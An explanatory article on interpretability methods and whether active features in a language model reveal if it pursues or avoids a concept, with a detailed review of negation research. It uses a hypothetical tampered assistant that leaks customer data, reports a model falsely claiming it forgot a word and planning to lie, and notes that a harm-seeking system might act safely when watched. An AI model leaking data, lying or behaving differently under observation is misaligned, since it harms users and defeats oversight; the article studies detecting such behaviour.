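# Telling pursuit of a concept from avoidance of it in a neural network's features

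## What it means to read a concept inside a language model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output and tries to work out what they represent. In language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, researchers have become fairly good at finding out which concepts are active at a given moment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept" broadly to mean a reusable unit of information that turns up in different contexts, such as "a dog" or "words of praise". People who worry about what AI systems might do want to know when concepts such as harm, fraud and secrecy are active, and also what the system is going to do about them.

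Suppose a company trains two assistants to handle its email. It trains the first to prevent data leaks, but someone tampers with the training of the second so that it causes leaks whenever it can. An employee asks each assistant to send a spreadsheet of customer records to an outside address. Both have to recognise that sending the file would be a leak, the first so that it can stop the leak and the second so that it can pick out files worth leaking. An engineer who inspects both networks at that moment finds an active feature labelled "data leak" in each. (A feature is a direction in the space of a network's internal numbers that tends to be active when a particular concept is relevant.) The engineer can't tell from the label alone which assistant is trying to prevent the leak and which is trying to cause it.

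An answer depends on what the engineer's tools measure, and on where the label came from.

### From text to the next token

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and uses 1,600 numbers in each list. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 48 in that model. The running list at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds its result to. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original list and the results of all the layers so far. An activation is the set of numbers at one layer and one token position while the network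 processes a text. All the tools below work on activations.

In symbols, with $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

In the first step, attention heads run in parallel and move information from earlier token positions to later ones. In the second, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the numbers at each position separately. In "the file does not contain customer records", for example, the "not" can therefore affect the activation at "records" only if an attention head carries information about it there.

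After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. An assistant sends an email by producing the tokens of a send command, so this is the last place where the two assistants can differ. The readout is the later weights that turn active features into an output or a choice.

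### Tools for reading an activation

The simplest tool is the linear probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one property from activations. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, write it as

$$f_c(h) = \sigma(w_c^\top h + b_c)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w_c$ and $b_c$ are numbers learned for the concept $c$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means that the activation resembles those from the positive training examples. So a great deal hangs on the examples. Ramnauth and Scassellati used prompts that evoke a concept against matched prompts that leave it out. A probe of that kind, trained on leaks, would very likely give both assistants a high score. The engineer could instead train one on assistants about to leak against assistants about to stop a leak, but that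 takes a supply of both kinds, already sorted.

A probe, even a linear one, may also pick up information that the network itself never uses. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, records the common view that this is a danger with complex probes and that linear ones are safer. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that view. It traced which parts of a network contribute to a linear probe's score and which contribute to the output. Removing the parts that contributed only to the probe made its score collapse, but flipped the output in at most 25 per cent of cases in any setting, and in most settings never flipped it. Removing the parts that contributed only to the output flipped it every time and left the probe's score almost unchanged.

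A concept vector needs no training at all, only subtraction. The researcher averages activations on the topic, averages activations on other topics, and takes the difference:

$$v_c = \bar{h}_c - \bar{h}_{\text{other}}, \qquad \cos(h, v_c) = \frac{h \cdot v_c}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert v_c \rVert}$$

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, used the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. Cosine similarity measures how closely an activation lines up with the resulting vector, from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the opposite direction. The arithmetic gives no reason to expect a value near −1 from an assistant that works against leaks, because the subtraction removes other topics but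 keeps whatever attitudes to this topic the examples happened to share.

Probes and concept vectors both require someone to choose the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation $x$ as a sum of a few features from a very large stock:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

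Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is its strength, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation. ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. Training rewards an accurate rebuild and penalises the total strength of the features, so nearly all of them stay at zero for any one token. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to a one-layer toy model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with up to 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

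The sum in that work recovered at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. This is a good result, but up to 35 per cent may not appear in any list of features. Also, because ReLU cuts off at zero, a feature such as "data leak" cannot have a negative value. If the network represents that a leak did not happen or must not happen, the SAE has to show this through another feature or miss it.

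Cosine similarity can also compare two features, and it then mostly reflects shared subject matter. Near an immunology feature, Templeton and colleagues found features for vaccines and immune responses, but also a cluster for weakened immune systems and the diseases that cause them.

SAEs are not the best tool for detecting a concept that one can name in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss an evaluation on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built on the raw activations. They argue that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. An auditor of a suspect assistant needs to find such concepts.

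Two further tools translate an activation into words from the model's own vocabulary. The logit lens, which the 2020 post *interpreting GPT* introduced, skips the remaining layers and applies the final step early:

$$\mathrm{logit\ lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

where "norm" is a routine rescaling. In GPT-2 the middle layers often gave sensible guesses at the next token, well before the model had settled on one. The post's author warned that this shows some of what is in the activation and not all of it.

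The logit lens takes for granted that every layer uses the same coordinates as the last one, which goes wrong in the earlier layers. The Jacobian lens corrects for this. If one nudges an activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the final layer shifts in response, both at that position and at later positions $t'$. A Jacobian is the table of all those shifts. The lens averages it over positions and over a thousand prompts, and then applies the unembedding:

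$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged, gives the logit lens. The averaging is meant to filter out how any one text uses a concept, so that the result is a ranked list of words that the activation would on average make the model more likely to produce, now or later. The tool covers only single-token words, gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, and shows little besides the next token in the last few layers.

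A word missing from such a list may still be present in the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that, in models with a hidden concept, a linear probe could identify the concept from the residual stream even where a direct vocabulary readout did not reveal it.

Finally, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces the natural language autoencoder, a pair of language models trained together. One learns to describe an activation in sentences, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from those sentences. The sentences can contain invented details.

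### Changing an activation to see what happens

Reading tools show what is there. To find out whether it does anything, researchers interfere with it. Steering adds a direction $v$ to the activation, with a strength $\alpha$. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along a direction ($\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length one). Patching replaces the activation with one from another run:

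$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v, \qquad h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}, \qquad h \leftarrow h^{\text{other run}}$$

Templeton and colleagues steered a model by fixing an SAE feature at an unnaturally high value. When they set the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Other trials were more like the case of the two assistants. Turning up a feature that is active on discussions of backdoors (hidden ways into a computer system) made the model write code containing one, and turning up a feature for secrecy made it plan, in a scratchpad, to lie to the user. Features with labels of this kind can therefore influence behaviour. But turning up the "data leak" feature in the protecting assistant might just as well produce more refusals, so these results don't show that the feature pushes towards leaking in both assistants.

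Ablation measures how much a feature affects the output, which can differ from how active the feature is. In the same study, the researchers gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which it completes with "Sacramento", and removed each active feature in turn. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal mattered most. The feature for California, which the answer plainly depends on, ranked 97th by activity. Templeton and colleagues admit that they picked a convenient example, but it is enough to show that a list of the most active features can miss influential ones.

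*Verbalizable Representations* used a narrow form of patching that exchanges one component of an activation and leaves the rest alone. Asked to think of a sport and name it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Soccer". After the researchers swapped the soccer component for the rugby one, it answered "Rugby". They then split ordinary concept vectors into a small part that the Jacobian lens can express, with about 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a large remainder. Swaps along the small part brought the new word into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swaps along the remainder. This suggests that two directions can both carry information about soccer, while perhaps only one of them has much effect on what the model reports.

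These interventions can provide evidence of influence, but none of them amounts to an explanation. Barez and colleagues draw this limit because steering can disturb several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour by a route the network does not normally take.

### How a feature gets its label

An SAE's features are numbered directions without names. To name one, researchers run the network over a large collection of texts, record how strongly the feature responds to each, and read the texts with the strongest responses. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20. With millions of features, this is too much to do by hand, so a language model usually writes the descriptions. In the basic version that Peng and colleagues describe, the model is given texts with high and low feature values and asked to state what the high ones have in common. To grade the description, a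 language model marks which texts in a set contain the concept, and the researchers check how well those marks agree with the feature's actual values.

A good grade is some evidence that a feature's description is accurate. When Claude 3 Opus rated about a thousand activations for each of four simple features in Claude 3 Sonnet, the strong activations all fitted the features' descriptions well. Whether a feature responds every time its concept comes up is harder to measure, and Templeton and colleagues did not manage to measure it rigorously. An inactive "data leak" feature would therefore be weak evidence that no leak is involved.

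The label "data leak" would come from the subject that the feature's top texts share. Those texts might include a news report about a breach, a lawyer's memo on the duty to notify customers, a security checklist and a thief's boast. A label can also describe a stance if the texts express one. Peng and colleagues list a feature from an SAE trained on speeches in the US Congress with the label "Criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress", which describes the speakers' stance as well as their topic. The texts that Templeton and colleagues used for their SAEs contained no conversations in the format of Claude's own chats, so the labels came from material in which the assistant was not doing anything.

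Bricken and colleagues distinguished the conditions under which a feature is active from its effects on later layers. A label based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly describes the conditions. Barez and colleagues require both before they call something a "feature". Feature-level reading, which infers what a system aims at from the labels of its active features, tends to rely on the conditions alone. Whether they can ever show that a system is pursuing a concept rather than avoiding it is a separate question.

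### Five ways for a concept to be in play

"The concept is active" covers several situations that have little in common apart from the concept.

| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| Mentioned | A table of contents lists "Chapter 4: Data leaks". |
| Affirmed | "The contractor leaked the customer records." |
| Negated | "The contractor did not leak the customer records." |
| Prohibited by someone else | The company instructs the assistant: "Do not reveal customer records." |
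| Avoided by the system itself | With no instruction about leaks, the assistant strips customer names from a file before sending it out. |

A statement's polarity is whether it asserts or denies its content. Instructions have polarity too, and a prohibition is an instruction not to do, say or think something. Avoidance is a system's own tendency to prevent the thing a concept names, and pursuit is its tendency to bring that thing about. An assistant pursuing a leak, for example, would attach a file with the names still in it.

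The rows of the table are easy to confuse because English uses "not" for most of them. Ramnauth and Scassellati distinguish two of them. They note that "not dangerous" changes the conditions under which a sentence is true, whereas an instruction to leave a topic out is meant to keep it from appearing in the text at all. Their experiments concern only the instruction. Wording can matter even within a single row. *Verbalizable Representations* reports different readings from "ignore" and "don't think about" for the same concept.

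The differences between the rows also appear in the two assistants. Both can receive the company's prohibition, word for word, but only one acts on it. Both can write "there was no leak" in a log, though for the leaking assistant the sentence would be a useful lie. Researchers therefore need separate evidence to extend a finding about how networks process negated sentences to prohibitions, and to extend a finding about prohibitions to what a system is disposed to do without instructions.

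Evidence is also harder to obtain for the rows at the bottom of the table. To study negation, an experimenter can delete the word "not" and compare the activations before and after. Avoidance may not depend on any word in the text, because the two assistants can receive exactly the same text and differ only in their trained weights.

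## Why a list of active features can leave a goal's direction open

The engineer who finds "data leak" active in both email assistants might hope to tell them apart by looking more closely at the feature. Perhaps it is stronger in the assistant that causes leaks. A short argument suggests that it need not be:

1. A system that avoids leaks selectively has to detect them, because it has to stop some emails and let others through.
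2. A system that causes leaks on purpose has to detect them too.
3. The label "data leak" describes the texts that activate the feature. It does not describe what the later layers do once the feature is active.
4. The feature's strength reflects how clearly a leak is in play, and this can be the same in both systems.
5. So something other than the strength of this feature has to settle whether the system moves towards a leak or away from one.

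Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits two incompatible hypotheses equally well. The word "selectively" matters because a system with no access to customer files, for example, can avoid leaks without representing them. An assistant that reads customer files all day and still has to send most of its emails can't avoid leaks unless it represents them.

Templeton and colleagues found a general harm feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, violence and abuse. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine and the model's answer began with "I", this feature contributed more strongly than any other to the next word, "cannot". An observer with only the feature's label would have seen "harm" while the model was refusing. The researchers similarly warn that activity in a feature for AI that endangers humans does not imply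 malicious goals, since the model may use the feature to explain that its training made it harmless.

Some measurements also support the third step, about labels. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, examined about 12,000 features from four language models. One was active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but turning it up made the model write about war. Both facts are needed to see that the feature is for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

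To test labels in bulk, the researchers amplified a feature, collected what the model then wrote, and gave another language model the label and three sets of texts. The second model had to pick the set produced with the feature amplified, and would be right a third of the time by guessing. For SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma-2, a small Google model, it picked correctly about 49 per cent of the time with labels based on activating texts, and 56.5 per cent with labels based on the words that a feature's direction promotes. The labels based on promoted words were worse at predicting which texts activate the feature, and labels that combined both kinds of information did best overall. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) draws a related distinction between features that mainly capture patterns in the input and features that mainly affect the output.

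Labels that describe the words a feature promotes would help the engineer somewhat. If the "data leak" feature promotes words of refusal in one assistant and file names in the other, that difference is a clue to their goals. If it promotes the word "leak" in both, the label doesn't help tell them apart, because a warning and a plan can both contain that word.

### A choice between two options

A toy case makes the argument exact. Suppose that a system has to choose between two options, and that its harm feature has a strength of 0.9 while it considers option A and 0.1 while it considers option B. The readout is a single weight $w$. It multiplies each strength to give a score, and the system takes the option with the higher score:

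$$s(A) = 0.9\,w, \qquad s(B) = 0.1\,w$$

| Readout weight | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | A, the harmful option |
| −1 | −0.9 | −0.1 | B, the safer option |

The two systems compute the same numbers until the readout multiplies by $w$. An engineer who records the harm feature throughout the deliberation therefore gets the same record from both, and would also get it from a system with $w = 0$, which is indifferent to harm. Measuring the 0.9 more precisely would not help the engineer determine $w$, because the feature's value does not depend on $w$.

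Interfering with the system does help show the goal's direction. If the engineer raises B's harm strength from 0.1 to 1.0, the system with the positive weight switches from A to B, and the system with the negative weight switches from B to A. They respond differently because their weights have opposite signs.

Unlike the single number in the toy case, a real readout runs through many layers, and the same feature may push one output up and another down, depending on what else is active. The toy case shows only that identical feature strengths can accompany opposite choices, not how often this happens in real networks.

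### Strengths that cannot go below zero

An ordinary SAE gives features only strengths of zero or more, so the sign of a feature's strength can't show whether the network is pursuing a concept or avoiding it. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) describes how this affects concepts with two opposite ends, such as male and female. If $d$ is the direction of the axis, a single number $\alpha$ could cover both ends, because $\alpha d$ points one way when $\alpha$ is positive and the other way when it is negative. An SAE without negative strengths has to use two features, with directions $d$ and $-d$, or lose one end. If it uses two, the engineer sees two entries with different labels, and the list doesn't show that they belong together.

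Which of these happens may depend on how often the concept comes up. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) works out the best possible non-negative SAE for data that vary along one axis. This SAE needs at most two features, which point in opposite directions, and only one if the value on that axis is zero more than half the time. Most text has nothing to do with data leaks, so a leak axis would presumably get a single feature, and the engineer would have no opposite feature to look for.

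Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to allow signed strengths. Their AbsTopK method first computes a raw score $u_i$ for each feature and then keeps the $k$ scores that are furthest from zero in either direction:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if } |u_i| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They trained such SAEs on four models, the largest being Qwen3-4B, with about four billion parameters. In pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", one feature was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". The signed SAEs also reconstructed activations more accurately than two non-negative kinds in most settings. On steering and probing, their table shows that AbsTopK came first in 40 of 48 comparisons across six tasks and eight layers, tied in one and lost seven, although they write that it won on every task.

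They also steered models towards refusing harmful requests. At one layer of Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK raised the score on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, from 17.0 to 81.3, while the score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell from 77.3 to 75.9. The non-negative SAEs reached 79.1 and 78.2 on HarmBench, and their MMLU scores fell slightly more. A concept vector reached 80.6 on HarmBench. Signed strengths therefore bring a fairly small gain.

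It is much less clear that the two ends of a signed feature usually mean opposite things. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) tested this blind on a signed SAE they had built. They sampled 150 features, collected texts for each end, removed the labels, and asked two language models to describe both ends and judge how they were related. The models agreed on 135 cases and found a clear opposition in 2 of them (1.5 per cent). They found none among random pairings, which is not significantly different. In the same test on a sample of AbsTopK features, the models judged the two ends unrelated in 59 per cent of cases.

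Wieciech and colleagues think they should have expected this. Training rewards an SAE for using one axis for two things that rarely occur together, whatever they mean. The man/woman feature looks like a lucky find, at least in models of one to three billion parameters, the only sizes they tested.

The two ends did have opposite effects, though. Wieciech and colleagues pushed each signed feature up and then down and compared the resulting shifts in the model's next-word predictions, scoring exact opposites as 1. Their signed features averaged 0.83. Pairs of non-negative features that pointed in nearly opposite directions scored between −0.38 and −0.71, so both members of a pair shifted the predictions in similar ways. A signed feature can therefore shift predictions in opposite ways even when nobody can say what its two ends have in common.

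### Harmful options and harmful aims

Suppose someone trains a signed SAE and does find a clean axis from safe to harmful. In the toy case, option A might now have a strength of +0.9 and option B a strength of −0.9. The system with a readout of +1 still picks A and the system with a readout of −1 still picks B, even though the strengths are the same in both. The sign of the strength indicates whether an option is safe or harmful, but the sign of the readout weight determines which kind the system picks.

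Philosophers call a state such as a belief, a desire or a supposition a propositional attitude, and they call the proposition it is about its content. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies this distinction to AI and argues that a list of active concepts leaves two things open. First, the list doesn't determine which proposition the system represents. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Second, knowing the proposition doesn't settle the system's attitude toward it. A system might believe that banks often deny loans to members of some group, or it might have this as a goal.

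Both gaps affect the email assistants. The leaking assistant has the content "the records leave the company" as a goal. The protecting assistant has the opposite content as a goal or, described another way, an aversion to the same content. An auditor who reads about last year's breach merely believes the content. A "data leak" feature could be active in all three cases.

Chalmers also separates attitudes that are currently active from dispositions, which can be inactive. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. He suggests that a neural network would have its active attitudes in the activations and its dispositions in the weights. So while the leaking assistant has nothing to leak, its aim may leave no trace in the activations for an SAE to find, however good the SAE is.

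Chalmers divides most theories of what an internal state represents into those that appeal to information and those that appeal to use. On the first kind of theory, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, so a state that responds to cats represents cats. On the second, it represents whatever it directs later processing and behaviour towards. Many philosophers now think that a complete theory needs both. A feature label based on the texts that activate the feature relies on information alone. But desire depends largely on use, because a system desires something, roughly, if it acts in ways that would bring it about, provided that its beliefs are true. Such a label is therefore better evidence of what a system detects than of what it wants.

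### Would more features be enough?

People who are more hopeful about SAEs can reasonably reply that the argument concerns one feature, while an SAE may have millions, and these need not all represent concepts. Chalmers accepts that some features might correspond to whole propositions or to attitudes, but he thinks the published work has not made this clear for goals.

Some features in Claude 3 Sonnet do seem to go beyond topics. Templeton and colleagues found separate features for sycophantic and sarcastic praise, even though a flatterer and a mocker may use much the same words. They also told the model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it falsely claimed that it had. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer, and when they turned it up, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. They hope that features will eventually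 show reliably whether a model is lying. By the same reasoning, an assistant that avoids leaks might have an active alarm or refusal feature that a leaking assistant lacks.

The reply is right on an important point, since the two toy systems had identical activations only because the example stipulated it. If two trained networks receive the same text and send different emails, their computations must differ somewhere. Some of their activations will therefore differ, unless the whole difference is in the final step from activations to words.

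Small changes in individual features can also add up to a clear signal across all of them, which one can miss by looking at features one at a time. Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared feature strengths for pairs of sentences from X-ray reports, such as "There is a small pleural effusion" and "There is no pleural effusion". In the 20 per cent of pairs that changed least, an ordinary SAE's feature strengths moved by only about 3 per cent in Qwen 2.5 and 1.6 per cent in GPT-2. Yet in a separate test on other negated sentences, the full set of Qwen features perfectly separated the affirmed versions from the negated ones. These sentences are statements, not goals, so the result supports the reply only by analogy.

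How much evidence the extra features provide depends on how often each one is active in systems with each aim, which their labels don't tell us. Suppose that an alarm feature is active in 80 per cent of systems that avoid leaks and in 20 per cent of systems that cause them. Finding it active then multiplies the odds of avoidance by four. If a harm feature is equally common in both groups, finding it active doesn't change the odds. Researchers have to measure these percentages on systems whose aims are already known, and the percentages may not apply to the suspect system if it differs from those systems.

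Without such measurements, "alarm" and "refusal" are ambiguous in the same way as "data leak". A burglar also has reason to think about alarms, and the leaking assistant might refuse things too, such as an auditor's request to see its outgoing mail. It seems quite likely that a rich set of features, tested on known cases, would often reveal whether a system is pursuing a concept or avoiding it, but the labels alone don't guarantee this.

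### Watching over many choices

The argument also applies only to a single moment, and it weakens when the systems are observed over time. A system that pursues harm should end up in harmful situations more often than one that avoids it. If both toy systems choose between A and B a hundred times, and the harm feature responds to the chosen option after each choice, the feature's average strength after the choices will be 0.9 in the pursuer and 0.1 in the avoider. With a long enough record, an engineer could use the harm feature alone to tell the two systems apart.

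A feature's average activation also depends on where the system works. If an assistant screens payments for fraud, its fraud feature will be active all day because of the job its owners gave it. This doesn't show that the assistant favors fraud, just as spending every shift among violent people doesn't show that a prison guard likes violence.

Suppose the guard always has to choose between situations with harm strengths of 0.95 and 0.85, and always takes the 0.85. A system that seeks harm works in a quiet office, where the options are 0.2 and 0.1, and always takes the 0.2. The averages are 0.85 for the guard and 0.2 for the harm-seeker, so anyone who ranks them by average activation will mistake the guard for the harm-seeker.

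The engineer can correct for this by comparing each choice with the average of the available options. The guard then scores −0.05 and the harm-seeker +0.05, which gets the direction right. But this comparison requires a record of the options each system did not choose, and a list of active features might not include them. The comparison can also fail if a harm-seeking system takes the safer option while it detects that someone is watching.

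## How a transformer computes "not Y"

In the toy case, one weight decided whether a harm feature pushed the system towards an option or away from it. A real network has no such single weight, so it has to reverse a concept's effect less directly. This is easiest to observe with the word "not", which an experimenter can add or remove. Language models have long had trouble with the word. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) found that BERT, an early Google model, was clearly insensitive to negation in sentences such as "A robin is not a ...".

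*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happens inside newer models. It uses prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", which a model should complete with a word like "dog" rather than "frog". The researchers wrote 81 such questions by hand, had GPT-4 extend the set to 162, and put each question into four wordings. This gave them 648 negated prompts, each paired with a version that has "indeed" in place of "not".

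A transformer can complete many prompts by something like adding up what each word contributes. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the word "Colosseum" makes Italian things more likely and "country" makes countries more likely, so both make "Italy" more likely. Addition fails for "not" because the word can attach to anything and so doesn't favour any particular answer. Adding its contribution to that of "amphibian" still gives "frog".

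Zhou and colleagues consider two ways around this. Under suppression, the network makes animals in general more likely, then makes amphibians less likely. Under construction, it turns "not an amphibian" into a positive concept, such as "mammal", which makes "dog" more likely. The difference matters to someone reading features, because the amphibian concept may still be readable under suppression while something acts against it, whereas under construction the features active at the output may include "mammal" but nothing about amphibians.

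### Models that notice the "not" and still get it wrong

Zhou and colleagues tested six base models, each with roughly seven billion parameters and trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right word a higher score than the wrong one. The models were right 92 to 97 per cent of the time on the "indeed" prompts but only 45 to 58 per cent of the time on the "not" prompts, which looks like guessing.

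It isn't guessing, as a second measure shows. Let $\ell_P(\text{dog})$ be the score that a model gives to "dog" after prompt $P$, and let

$$\Delta(P) = \ell_P(\text{dog}) - \ell_P(\text{frog})$$

A model is sensitive to the negation if $\Delta$ is larger after the "not" prompt than after the "indeed" prompt. Suppose "frog" leads "dog" by five points after "indeed" and by one point after "not". The model still wrongly answers "frog", but "not" has reduced the lead of "frog" by four points. By this measure, the six models were sensitive to the negation in 95 to 98 per cent of pairs.

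| Model | Right on "indeed" (%) | Right on "not" (%) | Sensitive to "not" (%) | Right on "not", late attention off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

The result doesn't depend on the choice of "dog" and "frog". Averaging over several acceptable answers on each side raised accuracy on the negated prompts to between 53 and 64 per cent, but the gap between accuracy and sensitivity remained. So the models process the "not", but something else often outweighs it.

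### One prompt through the layers

To find out how the processing works, Zhou and colleagues looked inside Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and Mistral-7B.

Zhou and colleagues first asked at which layer information about the "not" reaches the word "amphibian". They collected the residual stream at that word for the "not" and "indeed" versions of each prompt, found the direction that best separated the two groups, and tested it on held-out prompts. By layer 4, it separated them almost perfectly. The shift from "amphibian" to "not amphibian" was also in much the same direction as the corresponding shift for other concepts. The researchers think it plausible that the activation at this stage is the concept plus a general "not", which would mean that the amphibian concept has been marked as negated but not reversed.

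The network must still move this information to the end of the prompt, where it predicts the next word. To find the layers responsible, the researchers restricted attention at the last position, a few layers at a time, so that heads could attend only to the first token of the text and the current one. They kept the first token available because heads usually attend to it when they are inactive. A head restricted in this way can't bring in anything from "amphibian". Accuracy on the negated prompts dropped sharply when the restriction was applied around layer 14. A patching experiment, which replaced the attention outputs with those from the "indeed" run, also pointed to the middle layers, and results for Mistral-7B were similar.

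Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens, which translates internal numbers into vocabulary words, to the attention outputs of layers 10 to 18. When the prompt asked for something that is not a gas, the outputs favoured "solid". For "not in Asia" they favoured "America", and for "not located near the ocean" they favoured "inland". A language model then checked the ten most favoured words at each layer and found at least one that fitted "not Y" for over 80 per cent of the prompts. The same procedure on the words that the outputs pushed down found words related to Y, such as "Europeans" for "Europe", for over 30 per cent. Both percentages peaked at layer 14. The researchers conclude that the models use both construction and suppression, and that construction contributes more.

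The peak at layer 14 is better evidence than the totals. A prompt counted as a match if one of ten words fit at any of nine layers, so the annotating model had 90 chances per prompt to find one. There are also far more ways to be outside Asia than inside it, so a word for "not in Asia" is easier to find. But there is no particular reason for chance matches to cluster at layer 14, which is also where switching off attention does the most damage.

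After layer 14, the MLPs (the parts of each layer that transform one position at a time) contributed most to the right answer, especially those between about layers 17 and 25. Zhou and colleagues used SAEs to see which features were responsible. For a list of operating systems that are not open source, they found a feature at layer 21 that promotes "Win", "Windows" and ".exe". For substances that are not gases at room temperature, they found a feature at layer 22 that promotes "metal" and "silver". Neither feature obviously represents negation.

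This last stage rests on less evidence than the others. The researchers inspected about 50 features for each of roughly 20 prompts and found 13 they could interpret, spread across eight of the prompts. For the other prompts, either the features made no sense or the SAE's reconstruction error accounted for the whole effect.

### Late attention and the wrong answer

The network answers "frog" about half the time, which is odd if it builds a good representation of "not an amphibian" by the middle layers. Zhou and colleagues attribute these errors to attention heads in slightly later layers, which they call shortcut heads. These heads make words associated with "amphibian" more likely whether or not the prompt negates that word.

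In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off attention in a window around layer 17 improved accuracy on negated prompts, while switching it off in a much later window made little difference. Switching off all attention from a chosen layer to the end improved all six models, as the last column of the table shows. Llama went from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent and Mistral from 45.2 to 65.9. By the layer where this worked best, the models had almost reached their full accuracy on the "indeed" prompts, so later attention added little on those prompts.

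The habit seems to form early in training. In published snapshots of OLMo-2 from different points in its training, accuracy on negated prompts first drops sharply, then rises and levels off, although the model is sensitive to negation from an early stage.

The researchers picked the best layer for each model by trying every layer on the same prompts they used to measure the improvements, so the improvements are probably slightly overstated. Even with that layer, about a third of the answers stayed wrong. Shortcut heads are part of the problem, but the results don't rule out another cause.

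### Asking what is not the capital of Spain

Yoon, Lim and colleagues later looked for one in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026). They took questions with a definite answer, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and negated them with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". They built about 105,000 pairs of original and negated questions from six existing benchmarks, some of which use images. They then counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one.

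The eight models repeated their answers in 37 to 71 per cent of cases, Gemma 3-27B least often and Llama-3.1-8B most often. Among the commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 39.7 per cent of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52.0 per cent.

The questions are strange, so some of the repeats may come from models treating the "not" as a typing error. The questions were screened for grammar and ambiguity, but not for whether anyone would ask them. Still, the models didn't answer at random. When they changed their answer, the new one was of the right kind (another city, for instance) in 87 to 98 per cent of cases.

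On average, the open models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident of it, although greater confidence that Madrid is the capital ought to make Madrid easier to avoid. The models also tended to give certain replies to negated questions, and did badly when the usual reply was the answer they had to avoid. Gemma 3-12B changed its answer 53 per cent of the time when its usual reply differed from the answer to avoid, and 34 per cent of the time when the two were the same.

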